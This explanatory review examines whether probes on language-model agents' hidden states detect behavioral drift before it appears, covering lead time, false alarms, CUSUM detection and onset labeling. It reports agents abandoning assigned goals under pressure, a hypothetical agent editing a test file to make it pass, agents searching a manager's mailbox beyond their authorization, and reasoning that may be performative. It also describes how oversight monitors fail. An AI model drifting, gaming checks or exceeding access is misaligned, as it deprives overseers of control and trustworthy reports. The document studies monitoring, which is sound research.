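# Whether internal representation change precedes behavioral drift in language-model agents

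## What would it mean for internal change to come first?

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. The model writes a message containing an action, such as a search or a change to a file. Software carries out the action and returns the result as text, which the model reads before acting again. Each pass through the loop is a step, and a full attempt at the task is a run. Over a long run, the agent's actions sometimes depart from the task it was given, which researchers call drift.

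While a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers that its users never see, but anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record them. Researchers have asked whether these numbers change, or already indicate behavioral drift, before the agent's visible actions change. If so, a monitor could halt the agent or alert a person in time. But "before" can mean several things here, and evidence that internal change comes first in one sense is often not evidence that it does in another.

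### The agent loop

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, illustrate the loop with a simulated household. The agent must clean a tomato and put it on the shelf next to the stove, and it starts with a description of what is in the kitchen. It writes a short thought (it should check the refrigerator for a tomato) and then an action, open[refrigerator]. The simulator returns a message that the refrigerator is open and contains milk, a tomato, cheese and carrots. This message is added to the model's input, and the model chooses its next action. The agent draws each action a_t from a probability distribution that depends on the instruction and everything that has happened up to step t. The input text changes from step to step, while the model's weights stay fixed during the run.

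The same researchers describe a failed run in which an agent built on Llama-2 had to place a roll of paper next to a toilet. The agent walked to the toilet and searched the shelves, then acted as though the roll were in a drawer that did not exist. A final grade of "failed" doesn't show that the early steps were sensible, so finding out whether the internal or the behavioral change came first requires measuring both the model's internals and its behavior at each step.

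### Hidden states, probes and projections

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a vector of numbers, its hidden state. Laguna-XS.2, an open model that appears in one of the agent studies below, has 40 layers and 2,048 numbers in each vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the computation at layer ℓ as a sum:

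h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer adds to the running total, so information from an early layer can survive to the last one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this running total to a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to. After the last layer, the model turns the newest token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

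A single step may contain thousands of tokens, so "the hidden state at step t" needs a convention. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, take the state at the last token the model reads before it starts writing its action. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, take the last token the agent has written after a fixed number of turns. The choice matters. When Wang and colleagues predicted whether an agent needed to compress its history, the last-token state gave an AUROC of 0.831 and an average over all tokens gave 0.712. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

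The usual instrument for reading hidden states is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on recorded hidden states while leaving the model itself untouched. For a yes-or-no property it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers collect states with known labels, such as "this run later failed" and "this run succeeded", and adjust w and b until p is high for one group and low for the other. Then they test the probe on runs they did not use to fit it.

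When w has length one, the dot product w · h is a projection that measures how far the hidden state points along the direction w. Take an imaginary model whose hidden states have only two numbers, and let w = (0.8, 0.6) and b = −2. For the state h = (3, 1), the projection is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0, and the probe returns σ(1), about 0.73. If the state moves to (1, 2), the projection falls to 2.0 and the probe returns 0.5. If the state instead moves from (3, 1) to (0, 5), it moves further, but the projection is still 3.0 and the probe still returns 0.73.

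Hidden states change with every token, so saying only that a model's internals changed before its behavior is uninformative. A useful claim has to name a measure, and other things may have changed even if that measure did not. Barez and colleagues find good evidence that single directions capture some concepts, but also many counterexamples. They describe a check on probes, which can find patterns by luck because each hidden state contains thousands of numbers. Researchers train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much better the probe trained on the real labels does.

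### Behavioral drift and how researchers score it

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) provides a measure of drift that later studies have built on. The agent manages a simulated stock portfolio. In its system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of its context, the researchers tell it either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it holds. Each step is one financial quarter, in which the agent sees new prices and then trades. The researchers sorted the stocks into two clusters, one serving the assigned goal and the other serving the rival goal, so every purchase counts toward one of them.

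The agent then came under pressure. It received emails from unhappy stakeholders, distracting technical questions, and news that competitors were doing better. Once it had begun to stray, it also received articles praising the new strategy. None of the messages included an explicit instruction to change its goal.

The drift score measures how much less of its available budget an agent puts into goal-aligned stocks under pressure than in a baseline run without pressure. It is the baseline share minus the share under pressure, or zero if that difference is negative. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into aligned stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A separate score measures inaction, meaning a failure to sell stocks that no longer fit the goal.

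All four models tested drifted to some degree. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal. A prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only" nearly eliminated drift. Drift returned when the researchers had the agent pursue the rival goal for up to 64 quarters and then expected it to go back to its main goal unprompted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 such quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 such runs, though it scored 0.72 for drift through inaction in the hardest version.

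To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single repeated token of the same total length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the user messages but replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. Drift therefore seems to depend less on distance from the instruction than on how many examples the model has to imitate. Arike and colleagues treat the second experiment as only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

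Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models, between December 2025 and February 2026. They changed the score in a way that matters for questions of timing. The original covers everything up to a given quarter, so one stray quarter after twenty good ones barely moves it. The new score describes the portfolio at a single step:

GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total budget

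For a fully invested agent, this is the share of money in the wrong stocks. It can rise at one step and fall back to zero at the next.

Under direct pressure, every newer model showed little or no drift over 30 steps; only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then had the newer models continue, for ten steps, a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally increased it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning typically named the correct goal but struggled to act on it. GPT-5.1 was the only model that recovered consistently across the trading experiments. In a second simulation, in which the agent orders a hospital emergency queue, most models recovered after the same treatment, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*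 (2026) extends the question to coding agents and also identifies accumulated context as a likely factor, along with adversarial pressure and the model's own values.

Drift onset is the first step at which the agent's output departs from its goal, and that output includes the reasoning it writes before acting. In one transcript from these experiments, GPT-4o-mini notes which stock has the highest expected growth, writes that the fund needs to pivot toward sustainability, and then buys a different stock. A monitor that detects a change before the purchase may still detect it after the drift has appeared in the written reasoning. The prompt can also shift the onset. GPT-5-mini appeared to drift until Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the budget included money already invested; after that it adhered to its goal consistently. The review *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems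 In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no standard criterion for goal drift and treats the line between drift and acceptable adaptation as an open problem.

Some drift may have no onset. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's next-token probabilities differed from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, at each turn of a conversation. The gap hovered around a level characteristic of each model instead of continuing to grow. Reminders of the goal lowered that level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. The conversations were short, eight turns in one of the two tasks, so they are weak evidence about runs of a hundred steps. Still, where behavior fluctuates around a stable level, the question of whether internal change came first may have no answer.

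### Prediction, precedence and warning

In one sense internal change always comes first, because the model computes each token from hidden states that exist a moment before the token does. This is true of words that stay on task as well as words that drift, so the ordering doesn't help a monitor. Wang and colleagues' result is a little stronger, because a whole action follows the state they read. But their labels describe what the agent needs at that decision point, not what it will do several steps later.

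Three claims go beyond the trivial one.

Prediction means that the hidden state at step t carries information about behavior at a later step t+k. Researchers test this across many runs by checking whether states from runs that later drift score higher than states from runs that do not.

Internal change comes first if, within a single run, an internal measure holds steady and then shifts at one step, and the agent's behavior departs from the task at a later step. A difference between runs cannot establish this, because the claim is about a change within one run.

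Internal change can serve as a warning of behavioral drift if a monitor can use it to raise a useful alarm. The monitor's designers set a threshold in advance, using other runs, and the alarm sounds at the first step where the monitor's score crosses it. The alarm has to sound early enough for the operator to act, and rarely in runs without drift. It also has to give the operator more information than the visible transcript does, which is hard because the model computes its hidden states from that same text.

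A hypothetical run shows how these can differ. A coding agent must make a failing test pass without editing the test file, but edits it at step 7. Two probes, each with an alarm threshold of 0.5, score every step.

| Step | What the agent does | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the task | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Opens the source file | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 3 | Edits a function | 0.80 | 0.10 |
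| 4 | Runs the test, which fails | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 5 | Edits the function again | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 6 | Runs the test, which fails again | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 7 | Edits the test file (drift onset) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 8 | Runs the test, which passes | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 9 | Deletes a temporary file | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 10 | Reports success | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Probe A's score reflects the difficulty of the task, and agents often cheat on hard tasks, so the score predicts drift well across a large collection of runs. Within this run it stays at 0.80, so it shows no change before the drift, and it would be the same in a run of the same task where the agent behaved. The probe still triggers an alarm at step 1, which counts as a lead time of six steps and would look impressive in a results table. Probe B's score starts to rise at step 5, two steps before the drift, and crosses the threshold at step 6, so here the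 internal change does come first. One run isn't enough to tell whether B would make a useful warning. Its score might rise just as fast whenever a test fails, including in runs where the agent goes on to find an honest fix. It would then rise before every drift without predicting any of them. Someone reading the transcript would also have seen the failed test at step 4, before B's score changed.

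Probe A has a close counterpart in real data. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues took two programming tasks that the same agent had attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. They scored every run with its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, without looking at the run. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the score ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task, so their scores tie and the pair counts as half. The score ranks the remaining pair wrongly. The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.900 across both tasks, but exactly 0.5 within either one.

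The problem gets worse as the number of tasks grows. In one of their collections, with 500 tasks, only about 0.07% of the pairs compare two runs of the same task, so a pooled AUROC almost entirely reflects differences between tasks. This example measures task failure rather than drift, but the same reasoning applies to any outcome that is more common on some tasks than others. An operator can still use such a score to decide which tasks to supervise more closely from the start, but not which attempt to stop.

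One remedy is to label steps instead of whole runs. Kaur and colleagues paused at each step, let the agent continue from there many times, and used the outcomes to estimate how promising the run was at that point. A statistical procedure then sorted the steps into succeeding and failing, and linear probes on a version of Llama-2 separated the two with high accuracy in two simulated environments. Because the label can change partway through a run, a probe trained on it can learn from changes within the run. However, high accuracy over all steps could still come largely from telling easy tasks from hard ones, and it does not show that the probe's score changes before the agent's actions do.

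### Prediction does not establish cause

None of the three claims implies that the internal signal causes the drift. A probe finds whatever separates its two groups of examples, which the model may not use. For example, Barez and colleagues describe information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) lists this disconnect among the method's main limitations, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about cause. Wang and colleagues describe their own claims as "predictive rather than causal".

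The usual test of cause is steering. While the model is generating text, researchers add a multiple of a chosen direction to its hidden states and watch whether its behavior changes:

h_new = h + α × v

In the two-number example, adding 2 × (0.8, 0.6) to the state (1, 2) gives (2.6, 3.2) and raises the projection from 2.0 to 4.0. If pushing states along a supposed drift direction makes the agent leave its task more often, and pushing the other way keeps it on the task, that is evidence that the direction influences the behavior. Kaur and colleagues report that steering their agent toward directions they had identified with success improved its performance, though they call the experiment preliminary.

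A related test removes the direction. Subtracting the projection from (1, 2) leaves (−0.6, 0.8), whose projection is zero. If behavior then changes, the model was probably using that information. An absence of change is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Steering can also mislead, because a push along one direction can disturb several features at once and change behavior for reasons unrelated to the probe's label.

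An internal signal can help detect drift without causing it, just as smoke can reveal a fire it did not cause. Barez and colleagues accept probes for detection even where the probes cannot support claims about mechanism. However, a monitor that relies on a correlate of drift, such as the difficulty of the training tasks, cannot be expected to keep working on tasks where that correlation breaks.

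## How are lead time and false alarms measured?

Lead time compares drift onset with the first step t at which the monitor's score, s_t, reaches the alarm threshold h:

t_alarm = first step t at which s_t ≥ h

lead time = t_drift − t_alarm

If the alarm comes at step 6 and the agent drifts at step 9, the lead time is 3 steps. A negative lead time means the alarm came after the drift. If the score never reaches h, the drift counts as a miss and has no lead time.

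A long lead time means little by itself, because a monitor that fires at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead time but is useless. Weak monitors can come close to this in practice. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested several probes on a model that controls a robot. A probe that ranked steps barely better than chance (AUROC 0.557) had a lead time of 335 steps, compared with 182 steps for a probe with an AUROC of 0.815. The comparison is rough because the warnings in these runs also changed what the robot did.

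Lead times are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate. Researchers can use one set of runs to choose a threshold at which the monitor fires in, say, 5% of the runs without drift, and then apply the same threshold to new runs, including some that never drift. Along with any lead time, they should report the false-alarm rate on the new runs and the share of drifting runs that the monitor missed.

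*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) shows how much missed failures matter when measuring lead time. It tested monitors for detecting failures in language-model training, with a threshold that allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs. Excluding a monitor whose input included part of the definition of failure, the best one caught 41% of failures. Its median lead time for those failures was 60% of a run's computing budget. But with each missed failure counted as zero, it saved an average of 20% of the budget per failed run, while its false alarms wasted 17% of the budget per healthy run.

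The false-alarm rate on new runs can be far from the target. In *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), a monitor of a robot model's hidden states was set to a 5% false-alarm rate but averaged 26.5% on held-out tasks. The robot monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) raised false alarms in 8–9% of successful runs under most conditions and in 19–37% when changes in conditions compounded. For agents that operate a computer, *CURA* (2026) reports a median warning of 31 steps under a certified limit on false alarms. At the same false-alarm limit, its monitor caught more failures during the run than a simple rule based on run length.

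### From one step to a whole run

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but it matters whether it applies to a step or to a run. If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^50 = 1 − 0.605 = 0.395

The monitor interrupts about 39.5% of the runs in which nothing goes wrong. To interrupt only 1% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% per step. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) makes the same point about text. For documents of about 120 tokens, a false-alarm rate of 1% per document requires a rate of roughly one in 10,000 per token.

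Neighboring steps in an agent's run share most of their context, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If the score were the same at every step of a run, a false-alarm rate of 1% per step would also be 1% per run. If scores instead stayed constant for five steps at a time, a 50-step run would have ten independent chances of a false alarm, and the rate per run would be 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. The score crosses the threshold at an average of half a step per 50-step run however strongly the scores are correlated, but with stronger correlation the crossings are concentrated in fewer runs. Since nobody knows the correlation in advance, researchers have to count false alarms over whole runs.

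Correlation between steps also weakens the common remedy of sounding the alarm only after two crossings in a row. With a 1% false-crossing rate per step, the chance that two given steps both cross falsely is 1 in 10,000 if the steps are independent. But when the score barely changes between steps, the second crossing adds almost no evidence.

### How many of the alarms are true

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how common drift is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs drift, and a monitor catches 90% of the drifting runs with a false-alarm rate of 3% per run.

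| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that drift | 20 | 18 |
| Runs that do not drift | 980 | 29.4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 47.4 |

Only 18 of about 47 alarms are true, which gives the monitor a precision of 38%. If 200 of the 1,000 runs drifted, the same monitor would have a precision of 88%.

AUROC does not reflect this, because it compares one positive case with one negative case no matter how rare positives are. The monitor in the table has an AUROC of 0.935 when treated as a yes-or-no classifier, even though most of its alarms are false.

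Mahato and Ren's robot study has the same gap. They used OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. It attempted five simulated tasks, 20 times each. It succeeded in 57 of 100 runs normally, but in only 17 of 100 when the researchers covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle. They recorded internal activations at every step and trained linear probes to recognize the steps shortly before a failure.

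On the failed runs with the rectangle, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the robot's actions varied under small changes to the image scored 0.496. But the probe's AUPRC, which summarizes precision across all thresholds, was only 0.352. Only steps within 15 steps of the failure counted as positive, and these were a small part of a long run, so false positives outnumbered true ones even when the false positive rate was low.

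The high AUROC is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the training and test runs shared their tasks, starting positions and random seed. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering it, without retraining the probe, its AUROC fell to 0.689 and its AUPRC to 0.062. That is still better than chance, so the probe was detecting more than the black rectangle, but it may have been responding to poor image quality in general or to how far the run had progressed. The probe gave 3.32 warnings per undisturbed run, even though its threshold was set on undisturbed runs and each warning required two consecutive crossings. Many undisturbed runs also failed, so some of those warnings may have been justified.

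How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on what an alarm triggers. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked this out for a robot that stops and starts over at every alarm. Their break-even false-alarm rate is

f* = p / (1 − p) × d × (saving per caught failure) / (cost per false alarm)

where p is the share of runs that fail and d is the share of failures caught. In one of their main tests, 13.7% of runs failed. Even an ideal detector that recognized every failure at step 0 could afford false alarms in only about 3% of successful runs. A real monitor, which fired when the robot's arm stopped making progress, caught 88% of failures, but on average at step 133 of 220. That left little time to save and lowered the break-even rate to 1.01%. Its actual rate was 7.25%, so the operator would have done better to ignore it. These figures assume that a typical successful run costs a tenth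 as much as a reset. With a cheaper response, such as asking a person to take a look, the operator could tolerate more false alarms.

### Detecting a change while it happens

Statisticians have a theory for this kind of problem, called quickest change detection. A stream of measurements follows one distribution until an unknown moment and another distribution afterwards. The observer wants to notice the change quickly without raising many false alarms. The classic method, CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), goes back to work by E. S. Page in 1954. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change:

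S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log(p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t)))

Here p₀(x_t) is how likely the measurement x_t would be before the change, and p₁(x_t) is how likely it would be after. Measurements that look normal lower the total S_t, but never below zero, so a long normal period can't offset the evidence of a later change. The alarm sounds when S_t reaches a threshold h.

In a hypothetical example, a probe's scores average 0 while the agent is on task and 2 after an internal change, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The logarithm then simplifies to 2x − 2. The change happens at step 5, and h is 4.6.

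| Step | Score x | Evidence 2x − 2 | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 5 (internal change) | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 5.6 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at step 7, so the detection delay is two steps. The other standard measure is the average run length to a false alarm, which is the average number of steps before the monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains that a threshold of log γ guarantees an average of at least γ steps. The threshold of 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100, so false alarms come at most once per 100 steps on average.

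Reducing false alarms delays detection, which shortens the lead time. After the change, each step adds 2 units of evidence on average, so reaching the threshold of 4.6 takes about 2.3 steps. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that, when false alarms are rare, no method can do substantially better on the same data. But one false alarm per 100 steps is the same 1% rate per step that caused a false alarm in 39.5% of the 50-step runs above. Some researchers instead control the probability of any false alarm, which often lengthens the delay, according to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026). Limiting false alarms to 1% of 50-step runs would require an average of about 5,000 steps between them. That raises the threshold to 8.5, which takes about 4.3 steps to reach.

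Early warning of drift is harder than change detection, because the alarm has to fall between the internal change and the drift:

lead time = (t_drift − t_change) − detection delay

If the agent in the example drifts at step 9, the drift comes four steps after the internal change. The alarm comes two steps after the change, which leaves a lead time of two steps. With the stricter threshold, the alarm would typically come at about step 9, too late to be a warning. If the internal change and the drift happen at the same step, even the best detector will usually be late.

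In change detection, an alarm before step 5 would be a false alarm, but it would look like an early warning under the lead-time formula, as Probe A's alarm at step 1 did. To show that internal change comes first, researchers therefore need to estimate when the internal measure changed, as well as when the alarm sounded.

Itkin applied this theory to hallucinations, treating the first hallucinated token in a text as the change. The monitors used features such as word statistics and token probabilities, not hidden states. At an average of 100 tokens between false alarms, the fastest monitor caught only 24% of hallucinations and took 11.5 tokens to react to those. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the average delay ranged from 56 to 66 tokens across the monitors tested. The theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. Itkin attributes most of the gap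 to the monitor's score, which captured less than a quarter of the information in the features. The scores were also strongly correlated from token to token, which violates an assumption behind the formulas.

### Deciding where drift begins

Lead time depends on drift onset as much as on the alarm, and someone has to decide where the onset is. Any error goes straight into the result:

measured lead time = true lead time + (labeled onset − true onset)

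Suppose an agent starts to drift at step 7 and the monitor raises an alarm at step 8. The alarm is one step late, but if the labeled onset is step 10, it appears to be two steps early.

Defining drift by a rule can avoid the judgment. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that go beyond the access they were given, even though no attacker prompts them to. In one example, an agent asked to draft an email searches a manager's mailbox for extra material. The benchmark lists forbidden actions for each of its 648 tasks, and software checks every action against the list. This gives a definite onset, but the list cannot cover every violation. If the agent's first violation is not listed, the recorded onset is too late.

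The same researchers had three language models judge 600 of the drifting runs, and the results show how misleading agreement figures can be. The judges classified how the first violation related to the task, for example whether it helped complete it. They agreed 92.4% of the time, yet Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was only 0.045. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

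κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Nearly all the violations received the same label, so judges who assigned labels at random in those proportions would have agreed about 92% of the time. Another measure, Gwet's AC1, which is more reliable when labels are this lopsided, was 0.921. The judges labeled the kind of violation, and the rule had already fixed the step at which it occurred, so neither figure measures agreement about timing.

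*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of timing. The researchers took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, restarted the agent many times from different steps, and measured how its chance of success changed along each run. They also asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each of 57 runs, the 47 failures plus ten successful runs. Among pairs of judges from different model generations, the closest pair gave the same answer in 21 of the 57. The researchers tested 95 of the marked steps, and the agent's chance of success did not drop at 64 of them. About a quarter of the labels came after the agent already had almost no chance of success. The newest judges also marked a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs.

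Adding a human annotator did not settle where the first visible mistake occurred. The annotator and a fifth model chose the same answer in 15 of 30 failed runs, and the agent's chance of success did not drop at five of the ten human labels tested. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over many steps, so there was no single onset. The study is about failure rather than drift, and an agent can fail a task by misreading a file while still appearing to follow its instructions. Still, a claimed lead of two or three steps is hard to trust if readers cannot agree on the first visible mistake.

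Other studies report much better agreement. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the critical error with a kappa of 0.91 on one benchmark and 0.67 on a set of longer coding runs. The second figure excludes the 24 runs, out of 110, in which no two annotators chose the same step. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas between 0.78 and 0.94 for two people labeling failed coding runs. Both started from the same draft by a language model, which may have made their answers more similar.

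Part of the disagreement comes from how the onset of failure is defined. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the earliest deviation that led to a failure from the step whose correction would have avoided it. An agent might adopt a wrong assumption at step 3 and act on it at step 8, so using the second definition would add five steps to any lead time measured on that run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports that its robot monitor raised alarms slightly before the onset of failure, on average. GPT-5.2 labeled the onsets, and the average covers only the failures the monitor caught. Labels placed slightly too late could produce a result like this, so researchers who claim a short lead should check that it remains when they use the earliest plausible onset.

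### Run length and hindsight

Differences in run length can make a worthless monitor look good. A monitor that fires at random with a 1% chance at each step will fire at least once in 18% of runs that last 20 steps and in 63% of runs that last 100. If the successful runs are short and the failed ones long, this monitor appears to detect 63% of failures with an 18% false-alarm rate.

In Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' data, all 262 failures ran until a time limit of 220 steps, so counting the steps was enough to separate failures from successes with an AUROC of 1.000. When the researchers compared runs only over an early window, the AUROC of the monitor that tracked the arm's progress fell from 0.979 to 0.637. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* similarly guards against this by counting an alarm as early only if it comes before the task's shortest successful run would have ended. On one set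 of tasks, its monitor caught 48% of failures early by that standard. A medical study, *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (2025), instead selects cases so that patients with and without the event have similar lengths of recorded history.

This problem can affect probes because hidden states carry information about length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the hidden states of coding agents encoded position in the run (R² up to 0.98). When they pooled runs from different tasks, a baseline that used only the current token and turn counts beat their best probe, but within a task the baseline was at chance.

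Runs that end early also drop out of later comparisons, so a monitor may seem more accurate at step 20 than at step 5 only because the easy runs have finished. To rule this out, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed a fixed group of 63,657 runs that all lasted at least ten turns. A predictor based on the visible transcript still improved within tasks, from an AUROC of 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so dropout did not cause the gain.

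A subtler error is to use information from the future. Researchers often compare runs at the same fraction of their final length, as *Last Step Matters* (2026) does with 11 evenly spaced points per run. This is reasonable for describing finished runs, but a live monitor can't locate the 25% mark because the final length isn't known until the run ends. The amount of text available at that mark also reveals how long the run will be. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published failure predictor, its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark and 0.566 at a fixed turn with about the same amount of the run visible. Final length alone had an AUROC of 0.614.

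The same problem arises when researchers line up drifting runs by their onset and average the scores in the steps before it. A steady rise in the average towards the onset may be a warning of drift, or it may occur only because scores increase as runs get longer. Runs that never drift can't be lined up for comparison because they have no onset. *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction* (2018) describes the equivalent mistake in hospitals. A model that predicts death from data recorded 24 hours before the end of a stay relies on a time that no doctor knows in advance. It is also tested only on the easiest cases, those just before the end. The realistic test counts forward from admission. For an agent, the equivalent is to start the monitor at step 1, with the threshold already set, and record when it first fires in every run, whether or not the agent later drifts.

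## Do hidden states hold an answer or action before it is stated?

The simplest place to look for an early internal signal is within a single response. Two studies found such signals for text that came soon afterward. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) showed that Claude, Anthropic's language model, plans rhyming words before it completes a line of poetry, and Pal and colleagues (2023) showed that a single hidden state can contain enough information to predict several later tokens. An agent, however, may write hundreds of words of reasoning before it acts. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) build on these findings by asking whether an agent's hidden states indicate its action before that reasoning begins.

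### A decision to use a tool

They studied whether the model calls a tool, such as a weather service, or replies without one. Each example contains a user's request and a list of available tools. In one benchmark, When2Call, the right response may be a tool call, a direct answer, a question to the user or an admission that the tools cannot help. The other, built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), includes both requests that the tools can serve and ones they can't. The main experiments used two small open models that reason in writing before they respond, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B.

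The researchers recorded hidden states just before the first word of reasoning, at several points during the reasoning, and at its end. They trained a linear probe at each position and sampled layer to predict whether the model would call a tool. Before any reasoning, the best layer's probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth.

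The AUROC then dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end in more than 80% of examples. Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the models often encode a choice before they deliberate, and ask whether some of the reasoning is performative. Where the two predictions differed, the reasoning may have changed the decision, or the early prediction may have been wrong.

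Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the score drops because the reasoning introduces uncertainty. A state in the middle of a sentence may also mostly reflect the next few words, which would make the decision harder to read there even if it had not changed. Either way, a probe's score can fall and rise again within one response while the eventual action stays the same, so a change in the score does not necessarily mean that the action will change.

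It is also unclear how much of the early signal reflects a decision. In one example, a user asks the model to play "Baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Anyone who read the request and the tool list could predict that the model would not call the tool. The probe may be detecting that no tool fits the request, before the model has decided what to do. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the prompt text would show how much the hidden states add, but the main results do not include this comparison.

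### Steering the decision

To test whether the signal affects the choice, the researchers averaged the hidden states of examples that led to a tool call and subtracted the average for those that did not:

v = μ_tool − μ_no-tool

They steered the models by adding multiples of v to encourage tool calls or subtracting them to discourage tool calls. They tried each direction on 100 new examples in which the model had originally made the opposite choice. The table gives the share of choices that flipped at the strongest setting.

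| Model | Benchmark | Tool call removed | Tool call added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

(The same researchers elsewhere count 45 flips in 100 examples for the 49% result.) Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no choices, so disturbing the model in just any direction does not produce the effect. This is good evidence that the original direction influences tool use.

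The experiment is weaker evidence that the model had already chosen before it began reasoning. A multiple of 1 shifts a hidden state by the average difference between the two groups. The flips in the table required a multiple of 12, or 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, which probably pushes the states well outside their normal range. At a multiple of 4, the smallest the researchers tried, between 3% and 16% of choices flipped. They also applied the push while the model read the prompt and throughout generation, so the experiment does not isolate the state before the reasoning.

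Turning the reasoning off weakened the effect. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the share of added tool calls fell from 62% to 29%, and the share of removed ones from 49% to 18%. This suggests that the reasoning influences the action, and that the intervention may work partly by changing what the model writes in its reasoning.

In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, the examples that flipped under steering had longer reasoning without steering than the examples that resisted, though in one case the gap was tiny. Steering may mainly change decisions that the model already reasons about at length.

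### What the written reasoning does after a flip

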